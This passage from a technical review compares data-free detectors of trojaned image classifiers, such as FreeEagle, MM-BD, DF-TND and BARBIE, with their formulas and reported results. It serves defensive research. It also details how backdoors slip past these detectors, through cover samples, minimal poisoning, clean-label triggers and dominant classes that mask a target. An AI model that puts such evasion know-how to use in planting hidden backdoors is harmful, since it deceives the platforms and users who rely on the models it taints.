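The last row is a face-recognition network from their own experiments. One search took 14.6 seconds on average, so checking every target took 5.2 hours. At the same rate, checking every pair would take about nine months. Someone without data also has no source-class images to start from. Noise is a particularly bad substitute because it belongs to no class and may never activate a trojan that requires a stop sign.

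Accounting for natural similarity between classes is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Dogs look like cats, so in a clean CIFAR-10 network a dog's features also slightly raise the posterior for "cat". A detector that looks for a class favoured by the others will therefore flag "cat". Fu and colleagues found that this similarity can even help hide a trojan. If a weak trojan raises the score of a second class, that target class and "cat" both stand out a little but neither is a lone outlier, so the trojaned network can look more normal than a clean one.

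Some natural features behave almost exactly like triggers. In clean CIFAR-10 networks, Liu and colleagues found antler-like patterns that changed the prediction to "deer" on up to 80% of the images they tried. They also trojaned a network to predict "airplane" for images containing a yellow rectangle. Neural Cleanse produced something close to the rectangle in 60% of runs and what seemed to be a wing in the other 40%. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a similar case, in which a pattern resembling an airplane produced the prediction "airplane".

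All of these searches used real images, so clean data do not solve this problem either. *Pick your Poison* suggests repairing the suspect model first and using the repaired copy to guide the search, presumably because repair should disable a planted trigger but not a natural one like wings. But repair generally needs clean data. Wang, Xiang and colleagues call natural triggers intrinsic backdoors and consider ruling them out an open problem. They suspect that intrinsic backdoors explain their weaker results on networks that classify three-dimensional scans, where MM-BD wrongly flagged two of ten clean models and missed three of ten trojaned ones.

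The detector also needs a threshold that it can set without the model's data. The simplest solution is to compare the model's classes with each other, but the threshold then has to account for the number of classes. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of ordinary classes are more than two standard deviations from the mean on the suspicious side. In a clean model with 43 classes, at least one score would pass that mark about 63% of the time. Neural Cleanse uses a fixed cut-off of 2, regardless of the number of classes. It caused no false alarms on the clean networks in the original tests, but in the trojaned face-recognition network with 1,283 classes it flagged 23 untargeted classes along with the real target. MM-BD instead estimates the probability that the model's largest score would be so extreme if there were no trojan, and flags the model when that probability is below 5%.

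Such comparisons become unreliable when there are few classes, and with two classes there is only one other score to compare with. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their own detector has this limitation, but reply that data are much easier to collect for a task with few classes. ABS, for example, needs only two images for a two-class model. Their reply is reasonable for most tasks, but less so for rare-disease classification, which they use to motivate data-free detection. A classifier for a rare disease may well have just two classes, "disease" and "no disease", and the platform lacks images of the disease. One scan from a medical textbook might be enough for ABS, but it would be weak evidence for a verdict.

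A large platform could easily supply the computing time to run Neural Cleanse on new image classifiers, the only models it would need to scan this way. Neural Cleanse took Fu and colleagues about ten hours per traffic-sign network on one graphics processor (GPU). Image classifiers make up about 1% of the more popular models on Hugging Face, and the same share of the roughly 3,100 repositories created each day in 2025 would be about 34. Scanning 34 such networks a day would occupy about 14 GPUs. Searching every source-target pair, at the same time per search, would occupy about 600. Computing time therefore matters most for class-specific trojans and for models with many classes. Yu, Yin and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse needs more than 24 hours for one large network with 200 classes, even without searching pairs.

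### What three data-free detectors assume

FreeEagle, which is Fu and colleagues' detector, MM-BD and HTell all claim to work without data for the suspect model. They differ in what else they require:

| | FreeEagle | MM-BD | HTell |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | All training data and weights | Some training data, or in the hardest tests the whole training process | Training data, the training process or the weights directly |
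| Access to the suspect model | Architecture and weights | Logits, and gradients through the whole network | Architecture, and logits from the final part of the network; no gradients |
| Clean, surrogate or triggered inputs | None | None | None |
| Other models needed | Clean and trojaned models for calibration | None | 85 clean and 485 trojaned models for calibration |
| Threshold | Lowest that keeps the FPR on the calibration models at or below 5% | A probability below 5%, from the suspect's own classes | Highest TPR on the calibration models with an FPR below 5% |

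HTell requires the least access. Yu, Yin and colleagues say that the defender only sends internal features to the final part of the model and reads the logits, without needing that part's parameters or gradients. In practice the defender must still have the model itself, because a service that accepts pictures and returns labels provides no way to insert features between layers. The detector also has to run noise through the earlier layers to choose its probes.

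The largest disagreement is over whether the defender can use other models. Wang, Xiang and colleagues assume that no clean classifier exists for the same task, and argue that a defender who had one could use it instead of the suspect model. This is a strong objection to calibration for someone who has downloaded a single model and wants it to work. It is weaker for a platform deciding whether to host someone else's model, because the platform has no use for a replacement.

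The trojaned calibration models do not affect FreeEagle's threshold, because Fu and colleagues choose it from the false positive rate alone. They also set the typical score of a clean network to a constant, 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones. In HTell, Yu, Yin and colleagues use the calibration models to set the threshold and also to decide, for each architecture, what kind of random features to feed in and which statistic to compute from the outputs.

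Training these calibration models takes clean data for some task. A platform can use public datasets and train the models once for each common architecture. It would then have to assume that thresholds set on traffic signs and small photographs also suit a private medical classifier with the same architecture. MM-BD avoids this step, but it assumes that a clean model's class scores follow a known type of distribution and that no class has a naturally extreme score.

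## Searching for suspicious inputs starting from random noise

A detector that has no images can generate its own by gradient ascent. It starts with an image of random pixel values, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's response, and adjusts the pixels to strengthen that response. It repeats this step many times, which requires white-box access to the model but no data. The detector then checks whether the finished images favour one class to an unusual degree.

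### DF-TND

DF-TND, which had such uneven results in Fu and colleagues' comparison, looks for a shortcut inside the network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, reasoned that if a trigger can send any picture to the target class, some neurons late in the network must respond to it very strongly, whatever else the picture shows. A search for inputs that excite late neurons might then find the shortcut without knowing the trigger. For a noise image x, DF-TND looks for a mask m, a pattern p and a list of weights w that maximise

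Σ_j w_j r_j((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p) − λ‖m‖₁.

Here r_j is the activation of neuron j in the last layer of the feature extractor. The weights w_j cannot be negative and must add up to 1. For any image, the sum is largest when all the weight is on the most active neuron, so the search can concentrate on whichever neuron it can excite most. The mask and its penalty are the same as in Neural Cleanse, so DF-TND still favours small patches.

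This objective does not mention any class. DF-TND runs one search for each noise image and considers the classes only afterwards. If x_i′ is the optimised version of noise image x_i, and there are N such images, the average rise in the logit for class k is

L_k = (1/N) Σ_i [z_k(x_i′) − z_k(x_i)].

DF-TND flags the model if L_k reaches a threshold T for some class, and names that class as the target.

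In one trojaned CIFAR-10 network, the target class's logit rose by at least 600 on each of ten images, while no logit in a clean network rose by more than 10. The patterns recovered from clean networks looked like static, while those from trojaned networks often had the shape of the real trigger, such as a small cross, though not always its colour or position.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 both for CIFAR-10 networks and for networks trained on nine classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Starting from real images instead of noise raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 1 and left the ImageNet figure unchanged. However, they used only ten trojaned and ten clean networks. That gives 100 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network, so ranking a single pair wrongly lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0.99. The paper's introduction also lists traffic-sign networks, but they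 report results for those networks only with a related detector that needs at least one clean image per class.

Weaker trojans were harder to find. With 1% of the training pictures poisoned, the trigger worked 82% of the time and the AUROC was 0.94. With 0.5% poisoned, the trigger worked 30% of the time and the AUROC fell to 0.70. This drop matters less because few attackers would be satisfied with a trigger that fails so often.

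The threshold is a bigger problem. Any value of T between 55 and 400 detected more than 85% of the trojaned networks and correctly identified more than 90% of the clean ones, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues found this range on the networks they were testing. Logits have no fixed scale. Doubling every weight and bias in a network's final layer doubles every L_k without changing any predictions, so a threshold that suits one architecture may be useless for another. This may partly explain why DF-TND later did much better on some architectures than on others.

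### Two earlier routes

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tries to rebuild the missing data before looking for a trigger. It first uses model inversion, which searches for inputs that the model assigns to a chosen class with high probability, to produce a rough set of labelled stand-in images. It then trains a second network, called a generator, to take random numbers and a class t and produce a trigger for that class. The training rewards triggers that make the suspect model classify the stand-in images as t, and penalises large triggers. DeepInspect flags a class as a suspected target if its trigger is unusually small, using an outlier test with the same cut-off of 2 as in Neural Cleanse.

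DeepInspect distinguished all five trojaned networks tested from their clean counterparts. Because it uses one generator for all classes, it was also 9.7 times as fast as Neural Cleanse on a face-recognition network with 2,622 classes, though it was slower on small networks. Chen, Fu and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse on the same stand-in images. On traffic-sign networks with square triggers of various sizes, Neural Cleanse missed those with sides of 2, 12 and 16 pixels, while DeepInspect missed none. Only the misses at 2 and 12 pixels are evidence against the stand-in images, because Neural Cleanse also misses 16-pixel squares when it has real images.

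In the same year, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, took a different approach and learned a fixed set of probe images. They trained up to about 2,000 networks per dataset, half of them trojaned, and optimised up to ten images together with a small classifier that reads the networks' logits on those images and decides whether each network is trojaned. Checking a new network then takes about 20 milliseconds. They also tried the same classifier on plain noise images, which shows how much the optimisation contributes:

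| Networks tested | AUROC, ten noise images | AUROC, ten learned patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, VGG-like | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-like | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Detection using logits on unoptimised noise was little better than guessing, except on handwritten digits. The learned patterns did much better, including on triggers that were absent from the reference networks. But Kolouri and colleagues trained the reference networks on the same dataset as the networks under test, so checking a private medical classifier this way would require private medical images. The detection classifier also needs a fixed number of logits, 430 for ten patterns and 43 classes, and patterns learned on one type of architecture lost some accuracy on another.

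### MM-BD and the maximum margin

MM-BD needs neither stand-in data nor reference networks. It asks how far ahead of all the others each class can get. If an image produces logits of 9 for "stop", 4 for "speed limit" and 2 for "warning", the margin for "stop" is 9 − 4 = 5. For each class c, MM-BD searches for the image with the largest margin:

r_c = max over x of [z_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of z_k(x)].

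The search uses gradient ascent from random pixel values and keeps every pixel within its allowed range. It may stop at a local peak, so Wang, Xiang and colleagues ran it from 30 random starts for each class and kept the best result. This gives one number per class, the maximum margin statistic.

A simpler detector would maximise the logit z_c alone, but similar classes would then cause false alarms. In a clean network for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, an image that maximised the logit for "plunger" also produced a high logit for "drumstick", presumably because the two objects look alike. The margin for "plunger" was therefore small. When many classes have a similar class like this, a class without one looks like an outlier. Maximising the margin directly favours features that plungers have and drumsticks lack, and most classes then reach a decent margin.

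### Why a trojan should enlarge the margin

Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that the network overfits to the trigger, which raises the target class's logit and lowers the others. The yellow square is the same in every poisoned picture, whereas stop signs appear in training from different angles and in different light. The square must also override everything else in the picture, which still shows a stop sign. They checked this on two CIFAR-10 networks, one clean and one with a trojan whose target was "deer". When they maximised the logit for "deer", the other nine logits were much lower in the trojaned network than in the clean one, although the search objective did not penalise them.

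They also give a short derivation for a linear classifier, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose the classifier gets every training picture right by a margin of at least τ. Let x be a clean picture from source class s, and v a trigger that the attacker adds to it. Then

z_s(x) − z_t(x) ≥ τ (the clean picture belongs to s),

z_t(x + v) − z_s(x + v) ≥ τ (the poisoned picture carries the label t).

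In a linear classifier z(x + v) = z(x) + z(v), so adding the two lines cancels x and leaves

z_t(v) − z_s(v) ≥ 2τ.

The trigger has to cancel the evidence for the source class and then build an equal lead for the target class, so on its own it produces a margin of 2τ, twice that of an ordinary image. This suggests why MM-BD might work but does not prove that it does. The derivation compares the target only with the source class, and it sets no upper limit on the margins of the other classes, which could also exceed 2τ for some strange image. It also assumes a linear network, which real networks are not. The case for MM-BD therefore depends mostly on experiments.

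MM-BD does not assume that the trigger has a particular form. Neural Cleanse and DF-TND build candidate images from a mask and a pattern, while MM-BD can change every pixel freely. It does not need to reconstruct the trigger, because any image that activates the same internal features will produce the large margin. On CIFAR-10, it detected all ten trojans whose trigger was a slight warping of the image, and eight of ten whose trigger was different for every image.

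The repetition argument is weaker when the trigger is a natural feature or a mixture. Green meadows vary about as much as sheep do, so a network that learns to label sheep in meadows as wolves has no single pattern to overfit to. The main tests by Wang, Xiang and colleagues do not include such triggers.

### Testing the largest margin

MM-BD next has to decide whether the largest margin, r_max, is too large to be natural. It sets r_max aside and fits a Gamma distribution, a single-humped curve over the positive numbers, to the margins of the other classes. Setting r_max aside matters because a trojan's margin would otherwise stretch the curve and make itself look normal. The fitted curve is the null distribution, meaning the spread of margins to expect from classes that no trojan targets. If H₀(r) is the probability that an ordinary margin is below r, and the model has K classes, the p-value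 is

p = 1 − H₀(r_max)^(K−1).

The p-value p is the probability that the largest of K − 1 ordinary margins would exceed r_max. MM-BD flags the model if p is below 0.05 and names the class with the largest margin as the target.

Take a model with ten classes, nine of which have maximum margins of 13, 16, 17, 19, 20, 21, 24, 24 and 26. Their mean is 20 and their variance 16. The Gamma distribution with that mean and variance has a shape parameter of 25 and a scale parameter of 0.8. The verdict depends on the tenth class:

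| Largest margin | H₀(r_max) | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.9676 | 0.26 | Not flagged |
| 40 | 0.999965 | 0.0003 | Flagged |

A margin of 28 falls below the cut-off of about 31.6. It is the largest of the ten, but nine ordinary classes would produce a margin at least that large about a quarter of the time.

Because the test compares a model only with itself, it avoids DF-TND's problem with scale. Doubling all the logits doubles every margin and stretches the fitted curve by the same factor, which leaves the p-value unchanged. Wang, Xiang and colleagues could therefore use the same threshold of 0.05 for every dataset and architecture.

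### Reported results

The tests of MM-BD used four image datasets, mostly with 30 clean networks and 30 trojaned ones for each attack. A detection counted only if MM-BD also identified the right target class.

| Dataset | Classes | Architecture | Clean networks wrongly flagged | Trojaned networks detected, by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-18 | 13.3% | 76.7% to 100% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | MobileNet | 10% | 73.3% to 100% |
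| CIFAR-100 | 100 | VGG-16 | 0% | 90% to 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | ResNet-34 | 0% | 90% |

The triggers included patches, a faintly blended patch, a single brightened pixel and a chessboard pattern too faint to see. The range for CIFAR-100 excludes the chessboard result, which appears only in the paper's appendix, where MM-BD detected six out of ten trojans. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected 91% of the trojans on average without any images. Neural Cleanse averaged 69% with ten clean images per class, and wrongly flagged 43% of the clean networks.

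MM-BD was also faster. It took 27 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network and about eight minutes for a Tiny-ImageNet network, where Neural Cleanse took about three hours on the same kind of GPU. Later tests by others have been less favourable. *ArcGen* (2025) reports an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.94 depending on the architecture, and *No Trust Issues Here* (Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which MM-BD's accuracy was about 60%.

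### Where the reasoning breaks

A trojan that the network has barely learned causes little overfitting. Wang, Xiang and colleagues show this with a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. MM-BD detected ten out of ten such trojans when the trigger worked 94% of the time, eight at 88%, six at 65% and one at 11%. Yang and two of MM-BD's designers, Miller and Kesidis, found in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) that effective trojans can escape detection too. In their tests, the attacker poisoned as few pictures as possible while keeping the attack success rate high. Among class-agnostic trojans on CIFAR-10, MM-BD still caught 82% of those with a patch trigger, but none of those whose trigger was a subtle reduction in the number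 of colours.

Class-specific trojans are a more serious weakness than the original results suggest. Wang, Xiang and colleagues say that MM-BD works for any number of source classes, and on CIFAR-10 it detected 85% of trojans with one source class, against 98% of those with nine. But they did not add cover samples, which teach a network to ignore the trigger outside the source class. Yang and colleagues did, again with as little poisoning as possible:

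| Trigger, one source class | Detected without cover samples | Detected with cover samples |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 66% | 40% |
| Single pixel | 68% | 20% |
| Blended patch | 52% | 12% |
| Chessboard | 32% | 0% |

Cover samples probably weaken the overfitting itself, because the trigger appears in training with several labels and is no longer enough to predict the target class.

The test estimates the null distribution poorly when a model has few classes. CIFAR-10 leaves only nine margins to fit. A threshold of 0.05 should wrongly flag 5% of clean models, but it flagged 11.3% of Wang, Xiang and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 networks, which they attribute to the small number of margins. The test itself probably causes part of the excess, because it removes the largest margin before fitting even when the model is clean, which makes the curve too narrow. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 removed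 the false alarms but reduced the TPR from 91.3% to 82.3%. The test cannot run on a two-class model, because a two-parameter curve cannot be fitted to a single margin.

A class can have a large margin without a backdoor, either because it looks unlike all the others or because it had many more training pictures. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained clean networks with extra pictures of trucks and found that MM-BD tolerated a moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when it was severe. They suggest that imbalance may also explain the false alarms on traffic signs, where some signs are much more common than others. Developers often correct for imbalance during training, which should help, but a platform can't know whether an uploader did so.

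A naturally dominant class can also hide a trojan. Suppose the class with a margin of 26 in the example above had a margin of 38 instead, while the trojan's target class still had 40. The fitted curve would become much wider, and the p-value would rise from 0.0003 to about 0.09. MM-BD would pass the model, although the trojan was just as strong. In an all-to-all trojan, every class is a target, so there are no ordinary margins left to fit. The margins in such models are still unusually large, but a defender would need clean models to compare them with.

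Yang and colleagues propose a fix for dominant classes and weak trojans. A target class's margin comes partly from its natural features and partly from the trigger, while other classes' margins come only from their natural features. They therefore add a penalty that steers the search for each class away from images whose internal features resemble that class's natural ones. This removes most of the margin for ordinary classes, but a target class keeps the part that comes from the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the change raised detection of class-specific patch trojans with cover samples from 40% to 70% and cut false alarms from 14% to 4%. However, the improved detector needs about ten clean images of every class to learn the classes' natural features.

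## Testing the later layers with artificial internal features

A detector can also work without an input image. It generates artificial internal features, feeds them directly into the classifier part of the model and examines the resulting posteriors. FreeEagle (2023) and BARBIE (2025) optimise these features for each class by gradient descent, while HTell (2026) draws them at random.

### Why skip the early layers

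The main advantage of this approach is that the trigger's appearance matters much less. A yellow square, an old-photograph filter and a green meadow have almost nothing in common as pixels, but in each case the feature extractor has to turn the trigger into activations that push the classifier part toward the target class. Fu and colleagues reason that a detector that examines only the classifier part can look for this effect without knowing what kind of trigger causes it.

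They also say that the search space becomes much smaller. This is clearly true near the end of a network. The final layer of ResNet-18 receives 512 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072. It is less clear in the middle. In the standard version of VGG-16, the eighth layer, where FreeEagle starts, receives 4,096 numbers for the same picture. Starting there helps mostly because the search no longer has to work backwards through the early layers at every step.

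Artificial features have drawbacks too. A given combination of features may be impossible for any real image to produce, so an odd response to it may never matter in use. And if the feature extractor turns a stop sign with a yellow square into the ordinary features of a speed-limit sign, the classifier processes those features normally, and a detector that starts at the classifier will probably find nothing.

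### FreeEagle's matrix of posteriors

A trojaned classifier part gives priority to the trigger's features, and Fu and colleagues argue that this leaves a trace even when the trigger is absent. A clean stop sign still gets a posterior close to 1 for "stop", but too much of the small remainder goes to "speed limit". In their example, one class gets a posterior of 0.01 while another gets 0.00001. Real pictures show this trace unreliably, because some are much clearer examples of their class than others. Optimised features are more uniform, because the search for each class runs until it converges.

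FreeEagle works as follows:

1. Choose the layer that divides the feature extractor from the classifier part. Fu and colleagues suggest the middle of a network with up to 30 layers, and roughly the tenth layer of a deeper one. Too early a cut leaves the feature extractor too few layers to turn the trigger into features, and too late a cut helps an informed attacker.
2. For each class c, start from a random list of features h and adjust it by gradient descent to minimise −log p_c(h) + λ‖h‖₂, where p_c(h) is the posterior for class c. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as that posterior rises. The second is an L2 penalty, which keeps the features from growing without limit; λ is 0.005. If the layer before the cut can output only non-negative numbers, set any negative feature to zero after each step.
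3. Repeat the search from a second random start and average the two results.
4. Feed each class's averaged features through the classifier part and write the posteriors in a row. With n classes, the rows form an n by n matrix.
5. Set the diagonal to zero, because each class's posterior for itself is high by design. Then average each column. These n averages form the list v.

Here is an invented matrix for three classes, with the diagonal already at zero:

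| Features optimised for | Posterior for "stop" | Posterior for "speed limit" | Posterior for "warning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| "speed limit" | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| "warning" | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Column average | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The features for "stop" and "warning" both give "speed limit" an unusually high probability, so its column has the highest average. A class-specific trojan would raise only the entries for its source classes. If stop signs were the only source class in a 43-class network, an extra 0.08 in that row would add less than 0.002 to the column average. That increase can still stand out because the other averages are usually tiny, but it is a much weaker signal.

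The last step measures how far the highest average stands above the rest. If Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles of v, which mark off its middle half, the score is

s = (max v − Q3) / (Q3 − Q1).

Suppose a ten-class network has averages of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.60. Taking the quartiles as the medians of the lower and upper halves gives Q1 = 0.02 and Q3 = 0.05, so the score is 0.55 / 0.03, or about 18.3. If the last average is 0.06 instead of 0.60, the score is 0.01 / 0.03, or about 0.33. Real averages are much smaller, but scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change the score.

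### Why a low score is also suspicious

FreeEagle uses |s − s₀| rather than s itself, where s₀ is the constant for a typical clean network (1.0 for colour images). This can catch trojans masked by natural similarity between classes, because a weak trojan can lower s by putting another class alongside one such as "cat" at the top.

For example, take a clean network with averages of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08, where "cat" has 0.08. Its score is 1.0. If a weak trojan raises the lowest average from 0.01 to 0.07, the highest is still 0.08, but Q1 rises to 0.03 and Q3 to 0.06, so the score falls to 0.67. Under a one-sided test, this network would look less suspicious than the clean one, while FreeEagle gives it a distance of 0.33.

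With this correction, a clean network whose classes happen not to resemble one another could cause a false alarm. The earlier network with a score of 0.33, whose classes are almost evenly matched, is 0.67 from the constant, further than a network with a score of 1.6. Because the score never falls below zero, a colour-image network whose score is below the constant is at most 1.0 away from it. If the threshold set from the calibration models is above 1.0, only high scores can lead to a flag.

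### FreeEagle's own results

Fu and colleagues tested patches, blended pictures and filters on four datasets, using a different model architecture for each. False-positive rates were between 1% and 5% throughout.

| Dataset | Classes | Architecture | TPR, class-agnostic | TPR, class-specific | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 43 | GoogLeNet | 99% to 100% | 76% to 89% | 1,058 |
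| ImageNet subset | 20 | ResNet-50 | 86% to 99% | 73% to 78% | 602 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | VGG-16 | 73% to 98% | 71% to 74% | 81 |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | Seven-layer network | 79% to 97% | 70% to 78% | 18 |

On the best-known case, a class-agnostic patch on traffic signs, FreeEagle had a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 3%. Its class-specific results are more impressive because the other detectors did so poorly there. FreeEagle's TPRs ranged from 70% to 89%, while the best of the five others reached 43% on traffic signs, even though four of them had data. FreeEagle also detected 62% of trojans triggered by a natural feature and 86% of those that mixed two classes. Only ANP detected more of the mixtures, at 90%, and it had labelled images.

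Blended pictures were generally harder to detect than patches. Fu and colleagues suggest that a patch affects only a few neurons in the later layers, which must then form a strong link with the target class, whereas a blended picture can spread its effect over many. Detection also improved with more classes, which give the outlier test more to compare. This explanation is plausible, but the architecture changed along with the dataset, so the number of classes may not explain the whole difference.

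A platform does not know what kind of trojan it is looking for, so Fu and colleagues also pooled all their models and set one threshold. FreeEagle then had a TPR of 65% and an FPR of 4%, and ANP came second with a TPR of 33%. In the separate settings, FreeEagle's TPR averaged about 83%, weighted by the number of trojaned models in each. Its threshold depends only on clean models, which are the same for a given dataset and architecture whatever the attack. The drop therefore seems to come from using one threshold for several datasets and architectures, whose clean models presumably have different typical scores.

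FreeEagle's running times are reasonable for a detector that covers every source-target pair. On traffic signs, it runs 86 searches, two for each class, and the resulting matrix covers all 1,806 pairs. It is still slower than DF-TND, which took 13 to 106 seconds on the same networks.

The score relies on quartiles, which mean little when a model has few classes and nothing when it has two. With two classes, the quartile rule used above makes the larger average both the maximum and Q3, so the score is always zero, however strong the trojan. Other quartile rules just give a different constant. Fu and colleagues propose using the gap between the highest and lowest averages for such models, but leave this for future work. Unlike the ratio, the gap depends on the scale of the averages, so the threshold might transfer less well from one network to another.

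FreeEagle is also worse at telling trojaned networks from clean ones when developers trained them without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping, flipping or recolouring training pictures. Its performance drops most for class-specific trojans. Fu and colleagues reply that an attacker who skips augmentation gets a less reliable trojan and a less accurate model. This may deter some attackers, but the model only has to be accurate enough for people to download it. Honest developers who skip augmentation and unknowingly train on poisoned data would also produce trojaned models that are hard to detect.

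### BARBIE and the relative competition score

FreeEagle examines each class's features separately, whereas *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) blends the features of two classes and measures which class prevails. It was designed to withstand attacks that can shrink the distance between the features of triggered and clean pictures. Even in these attacks, a trigger has to change the classifier's output, so BARBIE measures influence on the output rather than distance.

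Let h_b be features that the classifier part assigns to class b, and h_k features that it assigns to class k. The relative competition score from b to k is the smallest β for which the classifier part assigns the blend

(1 − β)h_b + βh_k

to class k. A high score means that it takes a lot of k to overcome b. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two classes and the classifier part is linear. If h_b puts b ahead by 6 logits and h_k puts k ahead by 4, the blend reaches a tie when 6(1 − β) = 4β, so β is 0.6. If a trojan doubles b's lead to 12, the tie moves to 0.75. In a real network, the later layers are not linear and some third class may win partway, so the program has to test blends to find β.

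Zhang and colleagues first tried the score on real pictures, using clean and trojaned VGG-16 networks for CIFAR-10. The class averages they highlight in the clean network were 0.44 and 0.52. With a class-agnostic patch, triggered pictures gave the target class an average of 0.65, because their features were hard to override. With a class-specific patch, the source class had an unusually low average of 0.32, because the trigger easily overrides its features. The target class also had low values when every picture had its own trigger (0.17) and when the attacker had trained the network to keep triggered and clean features close together (0.35). These triggers depend on the picture that carries them, and their features are quickly overridden when blended with another picture's.

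A defender without pictures needs substitutes for these features, so BARBIE optimises two lists per class. The ordinary features for class k simply minimise ℓ_k(h), the cross-entropy loss for k. The isolated features minimise

ℓ_k(h) − (α / (n − 1)) Σ_{j ≠ k} ℓ_j(h),

which also rewards pushing down the posterior of every other class. For a trojan's target class, the ordinary features may mix the class's natural features with the trigger's. The extra term should favour the trigger's, because a trigger has to suppress all the competition. BARBIE then calculates the score for every pair of classes, blending the isolated features of b with the ordinary features of k.

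The isolated features mattered much more on CIFAR-10 than on traffic signs. Without them, the average TPR on CIFAR-10 was 41%, compared with 97% when α was 0.5, while the average on traffic signs was still 99%. In tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, cutting near the middle usually worked best. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early layers have not formed useful features, while late ones have mixed them with information about the label. For ResNet-50, this put the cut at layer 22, much deeper than FreeEagle's tenth layer.

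### What counts as abnormal for BARBIE

A trojan can raise or lower the scores and may affect the source or target class, so BARBIE tracks many indicators, 127 for a ten-class network. They include every individual score, each class's average score against the others in both directions, the difference between those two averages, and seven statistics for the whole matrix, such as its standard deviation and skewness. BARBIE records each indicator's range among known clean networks, widens it somewhat, and treats a suspect model with values outside these ranges as trojaned.

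The widening is necessary because each network is checked on more than a hundred indicators. Zhang and colleagues used about 60 clean networks per dataset. On any one indicator, another clean network has a 2 in 61 chance of being lower or higher than all 60. The indicators are related, so these chances can't simply be added, but without widening the FPR was between 16% and 22%. With widening, it was between 0.3% and 3.7% on the four main datasets.

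BARBIE's TPR was at least 91% for every class-agnostic trojan and at least 84% for every class-specific one, and it was 100% on many combinations. BARBIE also detected every all-to-all trojan on the four main datasets, and about 97% of those on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. A model with an all-to-all trojan has no ordinary classes for MM-BD to compare, but BARBIE compares the model's whole matrix with the matrices of clean networks. Across all the attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, the TPR was between 90% and 100% and the FPR was 5.5%.

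These figures are much better than FreeEagle's, though both detectors have done far worse in other researchers' tests. BARBIE also relies more than FreeEagle on resources beyond the suspect model. Unlike most calibrated detectors, it needs no trojaned networks to set its ranges, but it does need clean ones, and in the main tests these had the same architecture as the suspect and were trained on the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues expect a platform to get such networks from trusted third parties or its own collection. That is realistic for traffic signs but not for a private medical classifier, whose training scans are confidential. Zhang and colleagues also widened the ranges by a different amount for each dataset, and a platform would have to choose that amount for tasks it had never seen.

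### The clean part and the trigger part

FreeEagle and BARBIE both run an optimisation for every class. HTell dispenses with it, and the reason this might work is easiest to see in the final layer, where the logit for class i is w_i · h + b_i. Let h be the features of a clean picture and δ the change that the trigger makes to them. The triggered picture then has features h + δ. For the trojan to work, the target class t must beat every other class j by some margin Δ:

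(w_t − w_j) · h + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ.

Yu, Yin and colleagues, who designed HTell, and Yu, Fang and colleagues, in their own 2026 paper, call the first term the clean part and the other two together the trigger part. For example, if a picture of a stop sign has logits of 4 for "stop" and 2 for "speed limit", and the two biases are equal, the clean part is −2. It is negative because the picture shows a stop sign. If the trigger raises only the "speed limit" logit, to 7, the trigger part is +5 and the logit for "speed limit", the target class, is 3 higher than the logit for "stop".

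The same split helps explain why class-specific trojans are harder to find. Suppose that "speed limit" starts 2 logits behind on stop signs and 10 behind on warning signs. A class-agnostic trojan needs a trigger part of more than 10. One that affects only stop signs needs more than 2, and if δ is similar for both kinds of sign, it must stay below 10, or warning signs with the trigger would change class too. The attacker can therefore use a weaker trigger part, which leaves less for a detector to find. A network may also learn a special feature for "stop sign with yellow square". δ would then differ between classes, making the comparison less simple.

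Training can enlarge the trigger part in several ways. The term w_t · δ equals ‖w_t‖ ‖δ‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the target's weights and the trigger's features. Yu, Yin and colleagues cite evidence that δ tends to be nearly at right angles to clean features, and Yang and colleagues also build on this expectation. So cos φ may be close to zero at first, in which case the trigger contributes almost nothing to the target's logit. Training can make w_t longer, adjust some of its components to align better with δ, or raise the bias b_t. Which of these happens depends on the architecture, dataset and trigger.

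Some of these changes also affect pictures without triggers. This split assigns the bias difference to the trigger part, but the network adds b_t to the target's logit for every input. Longer weight vectors can also strengthen the target's response to features unrelated to the trigger. Yu, Yin and colleagues describe this geometrically, saying that the target class comes to occupy a larger or distorted region of the feature space. A random point is then more likely to land in that region.

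### HTell's random features

To check this idea, Yu, Yin and colleagues sampled random features and fed them to the classifier parts of GoogLeNets trojaned on CIFAR-10. Across a range of attacks, the random features produced target-class logits close to those produced by real pictures from the target class or by pictures with the trigger. Clean pictures from other classes produced much lower target-class logits.

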